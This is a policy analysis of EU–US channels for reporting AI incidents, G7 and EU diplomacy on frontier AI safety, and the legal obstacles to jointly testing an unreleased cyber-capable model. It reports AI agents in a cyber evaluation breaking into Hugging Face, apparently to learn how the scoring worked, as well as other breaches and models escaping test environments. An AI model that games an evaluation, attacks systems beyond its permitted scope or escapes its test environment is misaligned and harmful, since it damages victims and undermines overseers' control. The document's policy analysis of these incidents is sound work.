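Some findings are hard to classify. According to Newsbomb, Anthropic announced around 1 December that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, encryption standards that NIST published in 2024 to protect data against future quantum computers. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* describes the flaws as theoretical. The announcement described no attack, and no single company could repair a standard that many products use. But European governments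 would have wanted time to assess such a finding before it became public.

Software flaws that are already public don't need a new channel, because security teams in the EU and the US already use CVE, a catalogue of such flaws that the US government has long funded. ENISA is one of the bodies that assign its reference numbers. Deciding what to share before a fix exists is harder, especially when AI models find flaws faster than people can repair them.

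### The reporting channels

The EU has legal duties to report both incidents and flaws. The US federal channels are newer and mostly voluntary.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Foreign governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement |
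| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | National cyber response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National teams may share with foreign counterparts |
| Clearinghouse under the June order | AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to take part | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | None | Not mentioned |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI developers | The Force | None in law | No known provision |

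The AI Act sets no deadline in days for incident reports on general-purpose models, but the Code of Practice does. A developer that has signed the code has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

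DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes guidance and a template that the Commission has also drafted for reporting serious incidents. However, that guidance is for the Act's high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which have separate reporting rules.

Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if the EU has an arrangement with them that guarantees confidentiality. The EU does not appear to have one with the United States for AI incidents. Even if it did, it is unclear whether CAISI, a standards body, or the NSA, an intelligence agency, would count as a regulator. The Commission's AI Office could still send them a summary without confidential details, but another authority often needs those details to look for victims.

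The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices, has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws in their products since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being exploited, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The national team that receives the report normally shares it with its counterparts in other member states, but can delay this if wider circulation would be dangerous. Under the EU's NIS2 law, national teams may also exchange information with their counterparts outside the EU, which gives them a legal route to CISA that the AI Office lacks.

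This law doesn't require most of the flaws that AI models find to be reported. The reporting duty applies to the product's manufacturer, so it doesn't cover a developer whose model finds a flaw in somebody else's software. The manufacturer doesn't have to report the flaw until an attacker has used it, which excludes any flaw found through Project Glasswing that nobody had exploited. Anyone can report a flaw voluntarily.

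The White House order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings, and decide which repairs come first. This could save maintainers a lot of work, because companies scanning the same open-source project would otherwise send duplicate reports.

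Europeans would benefit from the patches, but the order does not entitle their governments to advance notice of a flaw. The NSA would be among the first to know about a flaw, and an unrepaired one could help it intercept foreign communications. The order directs the clearinghouse to work towards repairing flaws, but a European agency might still hesitate to send the clearinghouse details of a flaw in its own government's systems.

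The clearinghouse deals with flaws rather than incidents. In October, the Super Intelligence Force asked developers to report incidents, and it may make reporting mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires some developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. But most of the law's definition of these incidents concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an ordinary break-in might not count.

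### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

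The victim had therefore told the public four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause. A stricter deadline would not have helped in those four days, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's incidents took even longer to come out. According to Anadolu Agency, the breaches the company disclosed on 30 July dated back to April.

If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to send the AI Office a report. The reporting duty was already in force, although the Commission could not impose fines until August. Whether the duty covered this incident depends partly on the Act's disputed research exemption. Huijts warns in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that incidents during internal tests may fall outside the rules and go unreported. However, the Code, which OpenAI has signed, applies the duty to a model's whole life cycle.

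European officials were in talks with OpenAI by late July. It is not public whether the company had already sent them an incident report, since such reports are confidential. But under the Code a developer's report should identify the victims, and the Commission later had to ask whether any were in the EU, which suggests that it did not have a complete report. The clearest official route by which Europe obtained information was therefore the Commission's own request, weeks after the incident had become public.

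The American channels would not have filled the gap. The clearinghouse was due by 2 July but was designed for software flaws, and Trump did not announce the Super Intelligence Force until October. The victim could have alerted the authorities sooner than OpenAI. European data protection law, for instance, gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data that poses a risk to people. But a victim can describe only the intrusion and may not know that an AI model carried it out, or whose model it was.

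Public databases are a poor substitute for reports from developers. The OECD runs a monitor that collects and classifies news about AI incidents. Its *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) covers Henna Virkkunen's warning in August that some models had escaped. The monitor classified it as a "hazard", meaning a possible future harm, because the article mentioned no actual harm. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. The label may have been right for that article, but it would have misled an official who relied on it.

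### From Evian to the October summary

France had begun to raise AI safety in the G7 before the break-in. The group's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. On 29 May its digital ministers agreed a declaration in Paris. In it they said that AI models "may present certain risks" and that malicious actors could misuse them, and they promised an approach favourable to innovation. The text was modest, but Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, said the Americans had not even accepted the need to discuss the subject when negotiations began, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026).

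The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the American export order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, which made access the more urgent subject. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters report, says the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme through which foreign countries or companies could use advanced American models to improve their defences. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, pointed out that the two sides already used each other's technology and that their financial systems were connected.

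The leaders' joint statement on AI was narrower. In it, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

Macron also announced a platform on which "a few democracies" would discuss AI risks and define common standards. Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* quotes him as saying the work should be "finalised" in September. He wanted the countries' agencies to cooperate directly on security and cybersecurity so that governments could share information easily.

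At ministerial meetings in September and October, Le Hénanff asked the other G7 countries to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The French Senate's economic affairs committee heard her on 4 November, according to Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi : quels sont les impacts de l'IA ?* (2026). She told the committee that the United States was not ready to join a common statement with the other six and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relays Politico's report of her remarks.

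After a virtual meeting of technology ministers on 20 October, France, as chair, published a summary in its own name. The summary mentioned considering closer coordination on identifying risks, sharing data about incidents, and creating a separate high-level group. A chair can issue such a summary without everyone's approval, so it records what France had proposed and commits nobody, including the five other governments that seem to have been willing to sign something.

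### Was the American objection fair?

An unnamed White House official cited by Politico called the French proposal vaguely defined and said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed to the Super Intelligence Force as the American way of bringing government and industry together.

The complaint about vagueness has some basis, because the public descriptions of the proposal leave out who would run the tests, whether developers would supply unreleased models, and who could read the results. A high-level group cannot test models itself, so it would need laboratories such as UK AISI and CAISI, which already have their own agreements with developers.

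The objection that the G7 proposal would add bureaucracy is reasonable for testing methods, because the G7 would partly repeat existing work. The evaluation network that Britain coordinates already represents every G7 country, with Germany and Italy represented through the EU, but it has no known confidential channel for incident reports. The Super Intelligence Force can't provide one on its own, because its job is to advise the US government and an American body does not learn of every incident that foreign victims discover.

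The US government may have had other reasons for caution. Most frontier developers are American, so the United States would probably supply more information about its own companies than it received about foreign ones. As with test results, some of that information could reach the Commission and lead to a fine. A rule against using shared reports in enforcement might ease this concern, but the AI Office would find it awkward to ignore evidence of a breach.

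The United States would also benefit from exchanging incident information. If an American model broke into a European company, the company would have records of what the model did there, which the developer might lack. Allies could warn American agencies about incidents with European or Chinese models. An exchange limited to a few facts, such as the model, the date and the type of victim, would require little bureaucracy and reveal few commercial secrets.

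France planned to return to the talks in December. The timing is difficult because Washington wants to wait for an assessment that probably includes the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations, which are due only around February 2027. By then the United States will hold the G7 presidency and have more control over the agenda. Le Hénanff said France would meanwhile pursue the idea in Europe with the help of INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation, and Inria, a public research institute for computer science.

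### Appeals without Washington

Several governments also looked for support outside the G7. In her September State of the Union speech, von der Leyen promised closer cooperation on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

On 21 September she and 21 other leaders backed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched. The signatories asked governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents and to explore a new institution under the UN. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

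Macron followed on 9 November with his own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes incident reporting and verification as urgent and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers pledged to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties.

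The companies' support is useful because they hold the information that governments want. A developer could send the same incident report to Brussels, London and Tokyo without waiting for a treaty, if American security law allowed it. But a public directory would leave out the sensitive results that matter most for cyberattacks. The participants also did not agree on how much governments should align their rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries might monitor models differently.

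### What EU governments asked for

Within the EU, Hungary made the most concrete proposals. In an October paper, it called for a network of national contact points for use if a developer lost control of a model, and for a team of independent evaluators with security clearances. *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, on caleaeuropeana.ro, reports the details, citing Politico.

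With contact points, the AI Office would know whom to call in each capital if it learned on a Saturday night that an agent was moving through company networks in several countries. The contact points would help much less if the developer had not told the AI Office about the incident. Cleared evaluators could examine evidence that a government would not show to an ordinary contractor. The Commission's plan for a European evaluation body does not provide for this.

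Newsbomb reports that Hungary also wanted the law to require independent evaluators in frontier laboratories. They might then notice an incident before the company disclosed it. Most of these laboratories are in the United States, so an EU rule alone could not put inspectors in them. The EU could try to make such access a condition of selling a model in Europe, but that would give developers another reason to delay their European launches.

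In a letter before EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, Finland and Estonia asked for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models. They also wanted investment in European frontier models, whose developers Washington could not order to withhold them.

At the Dublin meeting, an informal session of the European Council, the leaders discussed AI in depth for the first time. They heard from the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. The main result The Brussels Times reports is an agreement to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. Von der Leyen's public remarks were mostly about industry, including plans to mobilise around €30 billion for seven large computing centres. The leaders do not appear to have adopted the contact points or the response plan.

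On 1 December, EU digital ministers called for an international agreement on AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay again calling for slower development of frontier models, and Hungary's Zoltán Tanács said that governments had to act if the head of a leading laboratory issued such a warning. The ministers had different priorities. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta wanted a global understanding that also covered propaganda and autonomous weapons. Poland's Dariusz Standerski asked for more investment and automated responses to cyberattacks, while Germany's Karsten Wildberger stressed the need to catch up with the leading AI developers, UA.News reports. The ministers did not jointly call for an incident exchange, although one could fit into any of these agendas.

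Britain hopes to succeed at the G20, a larger forum, after France failed at the G7. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a safety "pact" at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays another Politico report, he will need American and Chinese approval. Few people know what form the pact would take, and Britain is likely to start with private talks when it takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in December.

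## What a joint EU–US test of one unreleased model would require

No American developer appears to have given CAISI and the AI Office the same unreleased model to test together. Suppose one has a model with strong cyber capabilities, plans to launch it in the United States and Europe in two months, and offers to let both bodies test it together, without filters, for 30 days. Since the developer is willing, any remaining obstacle must come from the law or from one of the governments.

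### Permission to begin

CAISI could get access to the model under the kind of voluntary agreement it already has with five developers. The AI Office would need a contract with the developer, because its power to demand access probably does not cover a model not yet on the EU market. The AI Act does not forbid such a contract. The two sides would have to settle which version of the model the testers get, how much computing power comes with it and who may read the results. CAISI's agreement with the developer would also have to let it show results to a foreign regulator.

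The AI Office could propose a structured dialogue instead, but the developer's lawyers would probably prefer a contract. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, an invitation to such a dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine.

US law permits this step, but the White House could delay it. In September it reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, and it is unlikely to treat the AI Office better. A US review under the June order can last 30 days, which would use up half the time before launch. The developer could decline that review, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment of its model, and the NSA does not have to share the result with it.

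The developer apparently needs no export licence now to let European officials use a hosted model. The Commerce Department could change that within hours, as it did in June, and the test would have to stop. To reduce this risk, the developer could ask the department beforehand for a written opinion or for a licence that names the European testers. Either request would delay the test, and the department might refuse.

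Security clearances matter only if part of the test is classified, for example because CAISI's team uses intelligence about real attackers to design it. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007) covers this case. It requires a clearance for everyone who handles material marked "confidential" or higher, and each EU official's home country does the vetting. An outside expert working for the AI Office as a contractor would also need written American consent and premises fit to hold the material. If the AI Office does not have enough cleared staff, clearing more people could easily take longer than the test itself.

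The developer and the two authorities would then have to agree where to run the model. Copying its weights to a computer in Brussels would give the AI Office the most control but create a second copy that somebody could steal. The European testers could instead travel to CAISI, and the 2007 agreement provides for each side to confirm its visitors' clearances. They would still be subject to export law, because the deemed-export rule applies inside the United States. The simplest arrangement, which neither side's law rules out, is to leave the model on the developer's servers and let both teams connect to it.

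### One test, two thresholds

The AI Office and CAISI would be free to choose their tests, except that they could not use the NSA's benchmarks in the joint part because those are classified. Both could run the same unclassified cyber range and keep their private tests for separate work. This would show whether two laboratories get the same score from the same test, which neither the British–American tests of 2024 nor the international exercise of 2025 established.

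Ten runs per laboratory would be too few. Suppose the model's true success rate is 30% with one laboratory's set-up and 60% with the other's. Each laboratory would need about 42 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If each run cost as much and took as long as GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, 42 runs would cost about $18,000. With ten copies of the model running at once, they would take about nine days, so the comparison would fit within the month.

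Interpreting the score is harder because the EU and the US set different thresholds and publish different amounts of information about them.

| | EU | Public? | US | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category | Model with systemic risk | Yes | Covered frontier model | Yes |
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Yes | Advanced cyber capabilities above a threshold | Definition only; the threshold is classified |
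| Measure of cyber risk | Risk tiers that each developer sets under the Code of Practice | Depends on the developer | NSA benchmarks | No, classified |
| Who can designate a model | Commission | Yes | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Yes |
| Detailed procedure | Code of Practice and implementing regulation | Yes | August framework | No, although it is unclassified |

The law firm Cooley draws the same contrast between classified American benchmarks and public European criteria in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). But the EU's public number measures computing power, which is a poor guide to how well a model can hack.

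CAISI may not be able to explain the American threshold to the AI Office. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the NSA's director makes the final decision. The Next Web reports that officials tell even developers the threshold only "as appropriate". The AI Office could therefore learn that the model had solved the range in 25 of 42 runs, but not whether the United States considers that dangerous.

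### Company secrets and state secrets

The test would produce company secrets, such as the requests that get past the model's filters. It might also produce state secrets, which are subject to different rules, if the methods or findings reveal how American intelligence agencies attack networks.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and the experts who work for it, to keep confidential what they learn while applying the Act. Recital 167 lists the interests at stake, including trade secrets, national security, the integrity of legal proceedings and classified information. Article 78 probably applies to a voluntary test, since evaluating models is one of the AI Office's tasks, but a careful developer would write confidentiality into the contract.

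*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains that the protection gives way where EU law requires or allows disclosure, or where there is an overriding public interest. It also argues, from a data protection case before the EU's Court of Justice, that a company cannot make information secret simply by declaring it so, and that an authority has to weigh each claim. The implementing regulation follows this approach once the Commission has opened proceedings. If the Commission decides to disclose something that a developer considers secret, the developer has a week to object, and the Commission can then overrule the objection.

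Article 78 also limits what the Commission can send to Washington, because the EU has no known confidentiality arrangement with the United States for AI. This would block the AI Office from sending CAISI its detailed results without the developer's help. The developer can largely solve the problem by sending the same file to both bodies, since the trade secrets are its own.

The developer cannot give the same permission for classified findings. Here the 2007 agreement permits an exchange but imposes several conditions:

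- The security authorities must first agree that the recipient can protect the material.
- The recipient may use the material only for the purpose for which it received it, unless the sender approves another use in writing.
- The recipient needs the sender's written approval to pass the material on.
- Only the sender can declassify it.

Under the agreement, "the EU" means the Council, its secretariat and the Commission. This definition covers the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, but does not mention ENISA. The AI Office would probably need the US government's permission to show a classified US finding to ENISA's cyber specialists.

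The normal route for written material is also awkward, because American documents go to the Council's registry, which forwards them to the member states and the Commission. Few American officials would want 27 governments to receive a report on how an unreleased model breaks into networks. The agreement lets a sender address material to named officials for operational reasons, and a joint test would need that exception.

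The agreement doesn't require either side to share anything, but it has a clause allowing the EU and the US to conclude further agreements, and they have built on it before. A Council of the European Union text on the launch of Galileo satellites, Europe's equivalent of GPS, cites that clause and calls continuing exchange of information "indispensable". Officials could use the same clause for an agreement on AI testing. For now, the EU and the US have better rules for exchanging state secrets than for a software company's trade secrets.

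### Can the AI Office use what it learns?

Suppose the joint test shows that the model can defeat active defenders on a simulated network. Two months later, the developer launches it in Europe with a Model Report that rates its cyber capabilities much lower. The AI Office knows the report is wrong, and neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation clearly prevents it from acting on that knowledge.

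Under the regulation, by contrast, the limits on what the Commission may disclose from its files do not stop it from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". A company that voluntarily supplies documents is also taken to agree that the accused developer's outside lawyers and experts may see them in later proceedings. This matters if the documents came from a company other than the developer, such as a contractor that helped with the test.

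Even if the contract barred the AI Office from using the results as evidence, its staff would still know which questions to ask. After the launch, the office could formally request the developer's own data on the same capability, or order an evaluation and repeat the test. A promise never to do so would be hard to reconcile with the office's duty to supervise the developer, and a court might not enforce it. The Commission could more realistically promise to give the developer the findings first, with time to fix the model or correct the report before launch.

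Classified US findings have stronger protection. The 2007 agreement limits their use to the purpose for which the US government supplied them, so the AI Office would need written approval before using them against a developer. CAISI could therefore reassure a nervous company by having sensitive findings classified, if they met the criteria. But fewer European testers could then read them, and the developer might not be able to either.

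The rules on use allow the test but may deter the developer from offering its model. A company that gives the AI Office a model early gets expert advice but also gives a regulator its first evidence.

### "We test planes before flying them"

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed aviation safety as a precedent for this kind of cooperation at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. "We test planes before flying them", she told leaders and technology executives, according to Reuters, suggesting that the EU and the US could lead in AI as they do in aviation. Two days earlier, she had compared tests of frontier models to checks on aeroplanes and medical devices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade deficit hits €360b, Von der Leyen alarms at G7 summit* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive was in the audience on 17 June, five days after the American export order took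 the company's newest models offline. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reports that EU officials, including ENISA staff, were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

The comparison with aviation supports testing before release, but it is a much more demanding model for EU–US cooperation because the aviation agreement is binding and relies on two established regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each decide whether an aircraft design meets the applicable standards. The FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community* requires each side to accept the other's findings on the terms set out in annexes. The annex on airworthiness, the FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, applies this requirement to matters such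 as aircraft designs, noise and exhaust emissions.

If EASA approves a new European aircraft, the FAA does not have to start again. Each side keeps its own rules, and the annexes to the EU–US aviation safety agreement deal with the differences. The two sides write an annex only when they agree that their standards and procedures are compatible enough for one authority to check compliance for the other. Most of the conditions that make this possible are missing in AI.

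| Condition in the aviation agreement | Position in AI testing |
| --- | --- |
| Authorities that approve a product before use | Neither government approves models before release |
| Compatible standards and procedures | Different thresholds, and part of the American one is classified |
| Each authority may take part in the other's quality checks | No known equivalent between CAISI and the AI Office |
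| Information on accidents, on request | No known official channel |
| Rules on handling companies' confidential data | No known EU–US arrangement |
| Help for the other authority in inspecting companies | The US opposes foreign rules it finds burdensome |

The aviation agreement also commits both sides to assist in investigations of suspected violations and to notify each other when both have an interest. But in AI, the fear that information might reach a regulator is one reason not to share it.

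Aviation also differs from AI in that both sides build aircraft, while most frontier models are American. Boeing needs European approval and Airbus needs American approval, so each government gains when the other accepts its findings. An AI agreement would spare American developers a second set of tests, but it would give the US government access to few European models in return.

Models are also harder to certify than aircraft. An approved aircraft design stays the same until the manufacturer asks to change it, while a developer can improve a model under the same name or alter its filters overnight. Aircraft tests look for defects, but a cyber evaluation measures an ability that both defenders and attackers want, so a high score is not a failure in itself. An authority would have to judge the model's safeguards and customers as well as the model.

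The agreement took seven and a half years, even though the two industries' regulators had already worked together for decades. The European Commission asked member states for permission to negotiate in November 2003, according to its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2007), and European Sources Online dates the agreement's entry into force to 1 May 2011. If negotiations on AI began in December 2026 and took as long, they would finish in 2034. Even after 2011, EASA and the FAA needed a further plan before one could accept the other's approvals without its own technical review.

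Von der Leyen's comparison is more useful for some of the agreement's smaller parts. Each side kept the right to set its own level of protection and to act immediately on a danger. If talks fail to settle a disagreement over one side's findings, either side can suspend acceptance on 30 days' notice. An AI agreement with similar terms would let the EU rely on an American test without committing to do so permanently. Officials could also copy the rules on accident information and confidential data long before they could agree to accept each other's results.

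### Proposals for closing the gaps

**Common test protocols.** *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI Office and UK AISI develop consistent metrics, share evaluation tools and eventually recognise each other's results. The paper is about cooperation with Britain, but it suggests that its framework could serve for other partnerships. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans who want to work with Washington to present their efforts as cybersecurity or protection against catastrophic risks rather than as "AI safety". It recommends the international evaluation network as one forum.

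A common protocol would make scores comparable. CAISI and the AI Office could agree on the number of attempts, the token limit and how to check transcripts, while keeping the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. This is probably the easiest proposal to adopt, since both bodies already take part in the network. However, it would not give the AI Office a model to test, and each government would still decide for itself what level of capability is acceptable.

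**Accredited outside evaluators.** The European Commission's AI Office has been working with experts on how qualified and independent evaluators must be under the Code of Practice. Thurnherr and colleagues also call for consistent ways to accredit the organisations that develop evaluations. If both governments accepted the same accreditation, a developer could hire one laboratory and give its report to both. The White House Accord already relies on outside reviewers, so the idea has some support in Washington.

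This would keep the regulator out of the laboratory, which might make developers more willing to supply an unfiltered model. The regulator would still receive the results, because the Code's signatories have to pass such reports on. The laboratory's foreign staff would also remain subject to American export controls. Since developers would choose and pay the evaluator, accreditation would have to be strict enough to stop them from choosing a lenient one.

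With **secure remote access**, the model stays with its developer and the testers connect to it. The Commission's implementing regulation includes this among the forms of access the Commission can demand, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest joint research on methods that protect private information during audits. Remote access removes the risk of sending the weights abroad and lets two teams work at the same time.

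A joint test would still need American permission, because the June order cut off this kind of use. Logs are also a difficulty, because the Commission can have them switched off in a compulsory evaluation, while the American framework reportedly requires them. UK AISI's incident in July shows why somebody needs to keep logs. In a voluntary test, the authorities could keep them themselves and open them only if something went wrong.

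CAISI and the AI Office could exchange only results. CAISI would run its tests, the AI Office would run whatever tests it could, and they would then compare findings. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend shared interpretations and regular meetings about results. They say institutions should work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or special access to a model, and suggest joint tests mainly for models already on the market. The American and British institutes came close to this arrangement in 2024, although both had access to the model.

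If CAISI sent the AI Office its unclassified findings, no European would need access to the model, so the two sides would not have to settle where to run it or who could use it. CAISI would have to leave exploit code out of the report, because the code might count as controlled technology. The main remaining obstacle would be trust in the findings. The AI Office could learn little from a success rate alone, because faulty tests can lower it, as they did in the 2025 exercise. It would need to know at least how many attempts CAISI made, what limits and safeguards applied, and whether anyone had checked the transcripts.

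Of the four options, only exchanging results could plausibly work for this developer within two months. The developer would ask CAISI for an unclassified version of its findings and attach it to the report it must already send to the AI Office. This would need CAISI's agreement and probably the White House's tolerance, but no treaty, export licence or European clearance. The AI Office would learn what American testers had found in an unreleased model, but could not verify the findings until the model went on sale in Europe.
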